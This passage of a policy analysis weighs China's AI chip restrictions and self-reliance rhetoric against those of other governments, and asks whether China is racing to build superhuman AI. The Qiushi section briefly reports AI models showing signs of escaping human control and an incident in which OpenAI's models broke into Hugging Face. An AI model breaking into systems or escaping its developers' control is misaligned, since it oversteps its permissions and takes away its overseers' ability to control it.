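But rationing does not explain why Beijing made so few chips available. Beijing partly created the shortage, since Washington had approved several times as many chips as Beijing's reported limit of 200,000. Officials might have set a low limit to protect Huawei, contain a security risk or improve their position in trade talks.

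ByteDance and Tencent reportedly received about the same number of H200s, and other companies received similar amounts. This is weak evidence that the government wanted to keep several companies going until Chinese chips improved. If it had wanted to build the most powerful model as fast as possible, it might have given most of the chips to one developer, because training a very large model requires many chips in one place. However, companies could still have combined their H200s with Nvidia chips they already owned.

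### Smuggled and overseas computing

China gives up less by refusing chips if its companies can get computing power elsewhere. Many were already renting chips in South-East Asian data centres. If Beijing stops a company from buying 10,000 H200s but the company can rent 8,000 in Malaysia, it loses the use of only 2,000, although it has to pay rent and rely on a foreign operator.

Smuggling also reduces the loss. Three of Reuters' sources said small quantities of H200s had reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes, and dealers there were asking more than 20 million yuan each for servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington still bans from direct export to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) alleges that some of Nvidia's licence applications relied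 on possible fronts for smugglers. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) reports that, after a classified briefing, the chairs of two House committees accused China of smuggling chips and using American technology remotely. Their statement gave no quantities, and both chairs were arguing for tighter controls.

The price of an H200 server tripled, which suggests that smugglers and companies renting out computing power abroad could not easily supply what Chinese companies wanted. Overseas computing probably made it easier for China to refuse the H200s, but it can't be the whole explanation, since a government that cared only about total computing power would have accepted them as well.

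The remote-access rule of November 2026 made it harder to rent computing power abroad, and so harder to do without the H200s stockpiled in Hong Kong. If Beijing had been relying on overseas data centres, it should soon let in more of those chips. If it keeps them out even as rentals become scarce, it must have a strong reason, and protecting Chinese chipmakers would become a more likely one.

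## How do other governments talk about self-reliance?

Chinese officials spent much of 2025 and 2026 keeping out American chips that Chinese companies wanted. In November 2026, two US House committee chairmen warned American companies about Chinese AI models that some of those companies were using for free. If governments with different aims all talk about dependence in this way, we can infer little from it about any one government's aims.

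Suppose 20 governments are competing in AI and two of them seek dominance. Both call for self-reliance, and so do 15 of the other 18. A government picked at random has a 10 percent chance of seeking dominance. Learning that it calls for self-reliance raises the chance only to 2 in 17, or about 12 percent. If only 3 of the other 18 called for it, the chance would rise to 2 in 5, or 40 percent.

The United States, the European Union, India and Russia differ widely in wealth, political system and military aims, though they are not a representative sample.

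| | Words | Money or law | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Technological "dominance"; chipmaking back on American soil | CHIPS Act of 2022; $52.7 billion | 49 funded projects; TSMC's first Arizona factory in mass production |
| **European Union** | "Technological sovereignty" | Chips Act of 2023; seven planned AI "gigafactories" | Chip production likely to miss its 2030 target; AI chips still imported |
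| **India** | "Self-reliant India" | IndiaAI Mission of 2024; about $1.25 billion | Models for Indian languages, dependent on foreign chips |
| **Russia** | "Import substitution" | Industry plans from 2015; a 2022 decree against foreign software | Missed deadlines; advanced chips still come from abroad |

### The United States

The American share of the world's chipmaking capacity fell from around 37 percent in 1990 to about 10 percent in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*. Congress passed the CHIPS Act in 2022 to bring some of the industry back. Congress's auditor, GAO, counted $30.9 billion in grants to 19 companies, plus $5.5 billion in loans. The Commerce Department expected the projects to raise the American share of the most advanced logic chips from zero in 2022 to 20 percent by 2030.

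By August 2026 the programme had grown to 49 projects at 24 companies, according to GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026). The department had paid out $13.1 billion, Manufacturing Dive reported. Some projects have milestones as late as 2033, so it is too early to say whether the 20 percent forecast was realistic.

Much of the new capacity will belong to a foreign company, TSMC. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) puts TSMC's planned American investment at $265 billion, about five times the CHIPS Act budget. TSMC's second Arizona factory should start production in 2027, according to The News International's *Trump set to launch major TSMC expansion* (2026). Donald Trump broke ground on an expansion of the site in December 2026, which the White House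 announced under the title *President Trump Delivers Historic Investment in American Technological Dominance* (2026). Ding's objection to counting TSMC's plants in China as Chinese production also applies here, although Washington has less reason to fear that TSMC will cut off its supply.

Cytera (2026), in *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*, argues for a modest kind of self-reliance, saying that the United States "will never be entirely self-sufficient in chips" and should build strength at bottlenecks. He welcomes a July 2026 plan to give seven companies $874 million for technologies such as AI memory and equipment that moves data between chips with light.

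American leaders describe their aims less modestly. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with Trump calling it a national security imperative to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan also gives other reasons for self-reliance, including insurance and industrial development. It says domestic chipmaking would "protect our supply chains from disruption by foreign rivals" and create well-paid jobs. The plan proposes exporting complete packages of American chips, models and software to any country willing to join an American AI alliance, partly to keep those countries from becoming dependent on America's rivals.

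Even language this blunt did not reliably predict policy. The plan recommends stricter enforcement of export controls to deny adversaries computing power, but it came out in July 2025, the same month that the US government decided to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again.

The November 2026 report is about dependence on models. The Republican chairmen of the Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China wrote it, so it is not a statement of government policy. It compares Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that American telecoms companies once bought (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. The chairmen warn that "what begins as cheap to adopt can become costly to depend on", and their first group of recommendations is about building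 an American alternative.

Two of the companies they investigated show how much this dependence varies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses a customised version of Alibaba's Qwen for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb has paid Alibaba nothing for the model and runs it on servers in the United States, so Beijing could not simply switch it off. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system would take six months. If they were cut off, these companies would lose future updates but keep the models they had, whereas a chipmaker that lost its foreign suppliers might soon run out of parts.

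### The European Union

European leaders usually speak of "technological sovereignty", a vague phrase. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), two researchers at the University of Surrey, note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that similar claims of digital sovereignty have meant anything from full self-sufficiency to a preference for local suppliers.

EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. According to Xinhua, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said Europe planned seven AI gigafactories (very large computing centres) at a cost of about €30 billion. She put the cost of technological sovereignty as a whole at at least €500 billion.

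Woodward and Rogoyski describe an earlier version of the plan, with four or five centres of about 100,000 processors each. Seven centres of that size would have about 700,000 processors. A single American site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, already has around 550,000, and its owner says it can grow to a million. Europe would also pay roughly twice the American price for industrial electricity. The centres would give Europeans more control over where their data goes and who can use the machines, but the processors would still have to come from Nvidia or another foreign supplier.

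The EU's target for chip production, like Beijing's 70 percent target, was a better guide to what officials wanted than to what they could deliver. The EU's 2023 Chips Act came with a goal of making 20 percent of the world's chips by 2030. In 2025 the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, reported that the Commission itself forecast only 11.7 percent. Intel cancelled a planned €30 billion factory in Germany the same year.

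### India

Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi talks about self-reliance in much the same way as Xi. He made "Atmanirbhar Bharat", or self-reliant India, a national slogan in a speech in May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. He said that India's self-reliance would not be self-centred and would benefit the world. In his Independence Day speech in August 2025, he warned that a country's freedom comes into question when it depends too much on others.

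In March 2024 India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with a budget of about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years, less than 3 percent of China's third chip fund. Much of the money pays for shared computing power that researchers and start-ups can use cheaply, and the chips come from foreign companies such as Nvidia.

Woodward and Rogoyski find that India aims to build AI that is useful in India rather than match the world's best models. The government supports models such as Sarvam, which is trained on Indian languages and used in health and education. A new supercomputer in India relies on American chips and money from the United Arab Emirates. After a deadly border clash with Chinese troops in 2020, India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps but continued to welcome American technology companies.

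### Russia

Western countries sanctioned Russia for annexing Crimea in 2014. That December, President Vladimir Putin told parliament that sensible import substitution, the replacement of foreign goods with Russian ones, was a long-term priority whatever happened abroad. The government drew up plans for one industry after another. In March 2022, a month after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putin signed a decree banning state bodies from using foreign software in important parts of critical infrastructure from January 2025. Many operators were not ready in time, and officials began discussing later deadlines.

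The gap between announcements and results is widest in chips. Russian companies designed processors called Elbrus and Baikal, which officials promoted as domestic alternatives to Intel's. But TSMC manufactured the advanced versions, and it stopped supplying them after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Before then, the technology arm of the state-controlled bank Sberbank had tested Elbrus servers and found them far too slow for its needs. Russia has since obtained many foreign chips through intermediaries, particularly in China and Hong Kong, replacing some of its dependence on the West with dependence on China.

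Other Russian projects worked better. A domestic payment system kept bank cards working inside the country when Visa and Mastercard left in 2022. Russia also revived GLONASS, its alternative to GPS. In both cases the government had to build a network using fairly mature technology, which is much easier than catching up with TSMC.

Of the four governments, only Russia's presented its programme as protection against foreign pressure and later started a large war, which is a good reason not to treat defensive language as reassuring. But an outsider would not have foreseen the war from the speeches alone, since India and the EU were soon saying similar things. The build-up of Russian troops around Ukraine in 2021 was much better evidence. Russia also invaded before it could make its own chips, so dependence on foreign technology does not guarantee that a country will keep the peace.

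### Who could be independent?

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no state other than the United States and China is on a credible path to building the most capable AI models independently. According to an index they cite from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power for such models and produced all 50 of the top-ranked ones. About 70 percent of the national AI projects in the index have at least one foreign partner, usually an American one. Even the two leaders depend on advanced lithography machines made elsewhere and on Taiwanese factories.

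Older capabilities are easier to match. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months. After two years, a country could match a model using an eighth of the computing power its developer used, although the leaders would have moved on. Running an existing open-weight model on domestic machines is cheaper, and Woodward and Rogoyski advise most countries to aim for this. They put the cost of doing it for sensitive government work at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Some countries already have modest goals. Japan wants fallbacks in selected areas, and Britain does not claim in official documents that it will match the leading developers.

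Their main evidence that countries need a fallback is an American order from June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone. Two weeks later the department exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos, and foreign access to Fable returned on 1 July. Businesses and government users in allied countries had lost access without warning, and the French president said European governments could not build on AI that might disappear overnight.

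Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that they are generalising from a single case and that access partly returned within weeks. They still expect Washington to use the power again, because governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown it works. They also point to GPS, which the United States could deny to others in a crisis. Europe responded by building its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, and China built BeiDou.

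If allies with no plan to fight the United States still want an alternative to its technology, a rival's wish for one is weak evidence of hostility. The June order probably weakened that evidence further by giving many more governments a reason to talk about self-reliance as insurance.

### Swapping the speakers

An analyst can test an interpretation by attributing one government's words to another and asking whether their meaning seems to change. If Xi had called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", as the American government has, many American analysts would have treated it as an admission of strategic intent. Hardly anyone would have noticed if an American president had asked officials to "gain an advantage" in AI, as Xi did in April 2025.

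American officials have used the word "addicted" to describe both their own sales strategy and a threat from China. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Sixteen months later, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced the chairmen's finished report under the headline that China was trying to get American companies "addicted" to its AI.

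The House report cites researchers at a Chinese state academy who wrote about combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Specialists who rank Chinese sources by authority place academics low. An analyst who applied the same ranking to both countries would give Lutnick's remark more weight than the researchers', because he was a cabinet member.

Foreign critics make the same inference about Washington. Asia Times described the AI Action Plan as a vision of "a world controlled by all-knowing US technology". In Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), Chinese industry experts attributed the House inquiry to fear that the US would lose its "sci-tech hegemony". The House chairmen presented the inquiry as a way to protect against dependence, much as Beijing presents its own restrictions on foreign chips.

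Researchers could run the test properly by removing the names from a passage, then telling half of a group of analysts that it was Chinese and the other half that it was American. If 60 percent of the first half and 25 percent of the second called it aggressive, the label would account for the 35-point difference. The experiment could not show whether the analysts were wrong to let the label influence them.

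### Reasons to read the same words differently

A defender of the suspicious reading can reply that analysts know more about a government than its speeches. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10 percent chance that one government seeks dominance and a 40 percent chance that another does. Both then make the same statement, which a government seeking dominance is twice as likely to make as one that isn't. The estimates should rise to 18 and 57 percent. The analyst gives the statement the same weight in both cases, but the conclusions differ because the starting estimates do, and the analyst has to justify those with other evidence.

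A government's political system is one kind of evidence. DoorDash could choose Chinese models without permission and then explain its choice to Congress, while ByteDance reportedly needed approval from China's planning agency for each purchase of Nvidia's H200. A government with that much control over companies can more easily use foreign customers' dependence on them to exert pressure. The House report relies on this argument when it says Chinese developers answer to Beijing. The difference is not absolute, though, since the Commerce Department used a letter to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's models and published no criteria for the decision.

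Past conduct gives reason to distrust several governments. Russia's invasions justify more suspicion of its efforts to withstand sanctions than of India's. China has banned mineral exports to put pressure on the United States. But the United States has cut off ZTE and Huawei from American technology and later, briefly, its own allies. On the withdrawal of AI models alone, the American record gives French officials more reason to worry than China's does.

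The strongest reason to treat China differently from India or the EU is its military aims. China claims Taiwan and has not ruled out taking it by force, and a war there would probably stop the supply of TSMC's chips. If China made its own chips, it would have less to lose from such a war. Preparation for conflict is therefore a more plausible purpose for China's chip programme than for Europe's. The American factories in Arizona are also partly a precaution against this war.

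None of these facts comes from Xi's speeches about AI chips. They would justify nearly as much suspicion if he had never given those speeches, so an analyst who relies on them should not present the speeches as the source of the concern. Using the same facts both to show that a government is dangerous and to interpret its speeches as sinister would count them twice and exaggerate the evidence.

The same word can also be more informative from one government than from another, because governments differ in how they usually speak. The Trump administration often uses the word "dominance", as in its National Energy Dominance Council and its campaign for "maritime dominance". Chinese leaders have said for decades that China will never seek hegemony. That promise is easy to make, but an open call for dominance from Xi would break with it, and so would deserve more attention than another such call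 from the White House.

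## Does talk of self-reliance show an intention to win an AI race?

Xi has not openly called for China to dominate AI, but many people in Washington treat his push for self-reliance as a sign that he wants it to. Their argument usually has four steps:

1. China wants to be independent in AI.
2. It wants independence in order to become superior to the United States.
3. To become superior, it is racing to build the most powerful AI systems.
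4. China would therefore exploit any restraint that other countries showed.

The conclusion also matters to the American debate over slowing AI development. The journalist Derek Thompson often hears people in AI safety say that America must slow down before it builds a machine it can't control, but can't because China won't slow down (Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*).

Each step in the argument adds doubt. Suppose an analyst is 95 percent sure that China wants independence. If it does, the analyst sees a 50 percent chance that it wants independence in order to gain superiority. If that is the reason, the analyst sees a 40 percent chance that China is racing to build the most powerful systems, and if it is racing, an 80 percent chance that it would exploit a rival's restraint. The probability that all four claims are true is then 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 15 percent.

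The conclusion could still be true for other reasons. Even if China wanted self-reliance only as insurance, it might race because it feared what Washington would do with superhuman AI. It might also pull ahead without racing if American companies stopped.

China almost certainly wants technological independence, given the money it has spent and the Nvidia chips it has turned away. The other steps in the argument that it intends to win an AI race are harder to defend.

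### Three ways to win

"Winning" in AI can mean leading in industry, gaining a military advantage, or being first to build superhuman AI. A government would pursue each of these differently.

| Aim | What a government would do | Signs of it in China |
|---|---|---|
| **Leading in industry** | Spread AI through the economy and sell it abroad | National plans for adoption; free models that foreign companies use |
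| **Military advantage** | Bring civilian AI into the armed forces | Programmes that link companies and universities with the military |
| **Superhuman AI first** | Give the best available chips to a few developers and put speed first | Ambitious statements by companies; little in published state plans |

Timing matters much more for superhuman AI than for industry. Chinese carmakers started decades after their foreign rivals and still came to lead in electric cars. But some people in Washington expect the first country with superhuman AI to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to impose its will on everyone else. A government that believed this would think it had to get there first.

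### The 2030 goal

The main evidence that China wants superiority is the AI development plan that the State Council issued in July 2017. Its goals were for China to keep up with the world's leaders by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025, and reach a world-leading level in AI theory, technology and applications by 2030. Another aim was to seize the strategic initiative in international competition over AI. The plan came five years before the American restrictions on AI chips, so it was not a response to them.

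English translations hide an ambiguity in the plan's best-known phrase, which sets a goal for China to become the world's *zhuyao* centre of AI innovation by 2030. *Zhuyao* can mean "main" or "major", and Chinese has no articles, so a translator has to choose between "the world's primary centre", which would require China to overtake the United States, and "a major world centre", which would not.

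Even the stronger translation mostly describes leadership in science and industry. The plan sets a target of over 1 trillion yuan for the size of the AI industry in 2030. It lists general AI among its research topics but sets no date for building it. The text shows a clear ambition to lead, without making clear whether that includes building superhuman AI before anyone else.

### Is China racing to build the most powerful systems?

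Several Chinese companies say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match human experts across many fields. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that DeepSeek and its competitor Moonshot both call AGI their goal. Other Chinese companies have talked about recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI. Chorzempa considers himself an outlier in taking these ambitions so seriously, but the evidence for his view has grown. In a leaked transcript of a private investor meeting in May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said he was committed to building AGI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a survey of Chinese views, reports that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

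A company's ambition is evidence of the government's strategic intent only if the government supports that ambition. In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to pay attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The term is Chinese for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of tasks.

Beijing has been much more specific about putting AI to use. The State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025 covers science, industry, consumer products, public services, government and international cooperation. Its targets are for new AI devices and software agents to be in use across more than 70 percent of the relevant market by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that Xi sees AI as useful to many industries, whereas Americans judge every development by whether AGI is close. Sheehan also said that China's leaders care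 far more about AI than about any other technology, so their emphasis on application doesn't mean they are indifferent to it.

Spending fits this interpretation but is difficult to use as evidence. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together made capital investments of about $400 billion in 2025, much of it in AI data centres. On average, each spent more than five times what Alibaba planned to spend in a year. But Chinese companies might have spent more if they could have bought the chips, so the gap reflects China's capability as well as its intent.

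The H200 case separates the two better, because the chips were available. A government that expected the next two years to decide who controlled the world would have had good reason to let them all in and deal with Huawei later, but Beijing kept most of them out. This is fairly strong evidence against a sprint to superhuman AI, but not against a plan to overtake the United States over 10 or 20 years, for which China would need its own chips.

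Chinese researchers may also expect a slower route to AGI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that they tend to think human-level AI will need experience of the physical world, for instance through robots. Americans are more likely to expect sudden, rapid progress in software. Qian suggests that each side's expectations may reflect what it already has, since China is strong in robotics and short of chips. If so, Chinese views could change once China has more chips.

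### Military aims

The 2017 plan made closer cooperation between military and civilian AI research one of its main tasks. This task was part of a wider policy called military-civil fusion, under which companies and universities share technology with the armed forces. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. These texts make it hard to argue that China's interest in AI is purely commercial.

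Military aims are weaker evidence of a race to superhuman AI. An army can use AI to recognise targets, guide drones or plan deliveries, and many of these jobs need a small, reliable model rather than the most capable one. A military also has a strong reason to want domestic chips, because it can't depend on a likely enemy for parts. Military aims could therefore explain much of the self-reliance drive even if no one in Beijing were trying to build superhuman AI.

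The US military was also buying AI from civilian companies. It began Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, three months before China published its 2017 plan. An interest in military AI does not by itself show which side would start a war.

### The *Qiushi* essay on losing control

On 16 November 2026 the Party journal *Qiushi* published an essay on global AI governance by Qing Yuan, who warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing added that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people had not intended and might even threaten human survival. A government that wanted to build superhuman AI first would have some reason to play down such dangers.

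According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan calls this the strongest language on the subject in a Chinese outlet this authoritative. But its significance is uncertain. An intelligence explosion usually means a runaway process in which AI keeps improving itself, but some Chinese readers take Qing's phrase, *zhineng baofa*, more loosely to mean a burst of progress. The essay also gives no post or institution for Qing, and it may be the journal's opinion rather than a new policy. Still, the editors were evidently comfortable with the warning, since they repeated it in an extract on *Qiushi*'s website on 27 November.

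The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. Qing gave more space to subjects such as faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and poor countries' lack of computing power. Qing also accused unnamed countries of using export controls to split the AI supply chain, and blamed them for declining trust between major powers.

Qing's remedies included better monitoring, emergency plans, firm safety limits, and international cooperation that would start with uncontroversial subjects such as disaster relief. Qing did not propose slowing down. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Zhong Yan had written in a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website that the answer was certainly not to stop developing or using AI. Zhong blamed the incident partly on America's lack of attention to safety.

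The essay is modest evidence that Chinese leaders take the danger seriously, since leaders set on racing would gain little by letting the Party's main journal frighten officials about AI. But people can fear losing control of AI and still build it. Researchers at the American company Anthropic, for example, have warned that powerful models could escape human control and even cause human extinction, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), but Anthropic continues to develop such models.

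Beijing has also been suspicious of foreign calls to slow down. It dismissed some warnings as "fearmongering" and saw the calls as an attempt to hold China back, according to Thorbecke (2026), *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* A government trying to win a race could react this way, but so could one that only wanted to catch up.

### Would China exploit restraint?

People who expect China to exploit restraint often describe the two countries as in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, but both do better if neither races than if both do. For example, each side might get 4 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

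The risk of losing control can remove the incentive to race when the other side holds back. Suppose that if anyone races, there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster that leaves both sides with −10 instead. Racing alone is then worth 3.5 on average (0.9 × 5, minus 1), which is less than the 4 from mutual restraint. Each side would therefore hold back if it trusted the other to do so, but it would still race if it expected the other to race, because it would get −0.1 rather than −1. A government that believed Qing's warning would have less reason to exploit restraint, but it would need to be confident that Washington was holding back.

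Sheehan accepts that the two countries face something like a prisoner's dilemma but doubts that superhuman AI would bring a decisive strategic advantage. He told Thompson that nuclear security specialists find it hard to believe AI would let one country disable another's nuclear forces. If they are right, the reward for racing while the other country holds back is smaller than many people in Washington assume.

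The value of a lead also depends on how long it would last. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and argues that it makes no sense to sacrifice safety permanently for such a temporary advantage. But a small gap on tests doesn't firmly show that a lead would be brief, because companies may have stronger unreleased models, and AI that speeds up research could make a lead grow. A small gap is also a reason to keep racing, since a country that is only slightly ahead can lose its lead by pausing briefly.

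Chinese companies might not find it easy to take advantage of a pause by American companies. Chorzempa says they see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work. If they were eight months behind and American companies stopped for six, Chinese companies could close most of the gap by copying what is already public. They would then have to make more of the discoveries themselves, with fewer chips. The United States would lose much of its lead, but China would not necessarily end up far ahead.

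### How Washington uses Chinese texts

American officials have used China's stated ambitions to justify export controls. When the Commerce Department announced its restrictions on AI chips in October 2022, a senior official cited China's goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, as well as its surveillance and military modernisation. The 2030 goal came from China's 2017 AI plan.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. One of its members, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Critics replied that the commission's long report contained little evidence that the Chinese government was doing so.

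Companies have made similar arguments. In March 2025 OpenAI warned the White House of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri quotes this as an example of the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which Congress did not pass, likewise warned that America would lose to China without it.

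Abiri argues that the belief depends on three assumptions: that a lead will last, that regulation slows companies down substantially, and that the extra speed makes the country safer overall. Abiri thinks all three are false. Companies can invest with more confidence when the rules are clear, and fewer rules make it easier for terrorists or hostile states to misuse AI. This criticism would apply even if China were racing as hard as it could.

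Other scholars question whether the race exists. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence, and that American companies and officials have done much to promote the idea. In a 2018 paper, Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the danger of a real AI race from the danger of talking about one. Talk alone can start a race if people believe it, because it can make cooperation seem naive and encourage both sides to cut corners.

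Thompson notes that experts have become less certain since *The Most Dangerous Fiction* appeared that China isn't pursuing AGI, partly because of Liang's leaked remarks. The people who saw a race may have been right early, or Chinese companies may have responded to years of American talk about AGI. Either way, the companies' ambitions in 2026 can't show what the Chinese government intended in 2017.

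### The security dilemma

Each government can believe it is only defending itself while the other sees its actions as a threat. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. Washington restricts chip exports to China because it fears China's military. Beijing then spends more on its own chips because it fears a cut-off. Washington sees the spending as preparation for a confrontation and adds restrictions, which give Beijing another reason to spend. Asia Times reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that more controls will only push Chinese companies further towards self-sufficiency.

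This process can level off. Suppose each side takes 10 units of hostile measures a year whatever the other does, plus half of what the other side took the year before. Both will settle at 20 units a year. If the share is 80 percent instead of half, they will settle at 50, and if it is more than 100 percent, the measures will grow without limit. The security dilemma also doesn't fully explain China's chip policy, since the drive for self-reliance began years before the American controls.

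Robert Jervis explained in a 1978 article that the security dilemma is most dangerous when attacking is easier than defending and weapons for attack look the same as weapons for defence. AI chips are an extreme example of the second condition, because a company can use the same chips to design a drug or to find weaknesses in a power grid. Preparing an economy to withstand sanctions is just as ambiguous.

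In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis compared two models that lead to opposite advice.

| | Spiral model | Deterrence model |
|---|---|---|
| **What the rival wants** | Security | To expand its power |
| **Why conflict grows** | Each side's defences frighten the other | The rival thinks it can get away with more |
| **What to do** | Reassure the rival and offer concessions | Show strength and refuse concessions |
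| **The danger if the model is wrong** | Concessions encourage an aggressor | Firmness turns a frightened state into an enemy |
| **Usual historical example** | The years before the First World War | The years before the Second World War |

The spiral model supports narrow export controls with clear limits and a way for China to get them lifted, while the deterrence model supports broad controls that Washington keeps in place regardless of Chinese protests.

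It is hard to tell from a rival's behaviour which model is right. Supporters of the spiral model might have expected China to relax when Washington unblocked sales of the H20, but Beijing discouraged companies from buying it. Supporters of the deterrence model could say this shows that concessions don't work, and the other side could reply that Lutnick's remark about addiction had undermined this one. The concession was too mixed a message to test either model fairly.

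Chinese commentators can make the same mistake about the United States. Asia Times reported that, before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, some said the Trump administration had asked for AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand. If Washington meant the offer as reassurance, these commentators misread it as a sign of weakness.

A government also has to consider which mistake would be worse. Suppose that being firm with a China that only wants security would do the United States 30 units of harm, by speeding up an unnecessary rivalry, and that making concessions to a China that wants dominance would do 60. Firmness is then the better choice if the chance that China wants dominance is above one in three. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the chance would have to be above one in two. A supporter of export controls can therefore admit that the evidence of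 China's intentions is weak, but should then defend these estimates of harm instead of quoting Xi.

### What Trump and Xi said in autumn 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI twice in two months, and Xi was usually more cautious in public. At the White House on 24 September, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted restrictions (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026). Their officials had just held a first AI dialogue (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

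The two governments then announced further talks on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's statement used the term "AI", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Someone who read only the American version might conclude that Xi had endorsed Trump's term, or even that China had publicly accepted superintelligence as the subject of the talks.

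Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. That day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). He also promised to oppose rules that would stifle it. The next day he said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", as jacquesthibs recounts.

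Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific, saying that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). China's summary of the meeting has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for the two countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. It doesn't mention guardrails or military decisions (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). Bessent may have overstated what Xi accepted, or Beijing may have preferred not to publicise the agreement.

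Judged by its statements alone, the United States seemed more determined to race. Trump opposed restrictions, and Bessent said in the same interview that American laboratories must keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. But Xi might call for safeguards whether he wanted to avoid a race or to win one later, because a country that is behind has more to gain if the country ahead is cautious. Neither government accepted a limit on how powerful its models could become or how many chips it could use to train them.

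Human control is also compatible with all three ways of winning. A company can sell AI that people supervise, and an army can win a battle with weapons that fire only with an officer's approval. Even a government that wanted to develop superhuman AI first would want to control it.

The incident channel could eventually produce better evidence than the speeches. A report from Beijing that a Chinese model had escaped its developers' control would embarrass the Party and give Washington another argument for restrictions, so a government that merely wanted to look responsible would be unlikely to send one.

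## How should words be weighed against policy?

Signalling theory advises officials to discount statements that any government could easily make and to look for acts that a government with other aims would be unwilling to take. Archives suggest that leaders often rely instead on their impressions of the people they meet, and that intelligence agencies often count weapons.

### What leaders and intelligence agencies look at

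The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports for *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013). She compared how leaders and intelligence agencies judged an adversary in three cases: Britain facing Nazi Germany in the 1930s, the Carter administration facing the Soviet Union, and the second Reagan administration facing the Soviet Union as the Cold War ended.

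Leaders paid close attention to tone of voice, mannerisms and mood. Neville Chamberlain and other British officials repeatedly cited Hitler's private assurances, which required no sacrifice from Hitler. Personal meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev also helped transform Reagan's view of Soviet intentions, although Gorbachev was also giving up a great deal in concessions at the time.

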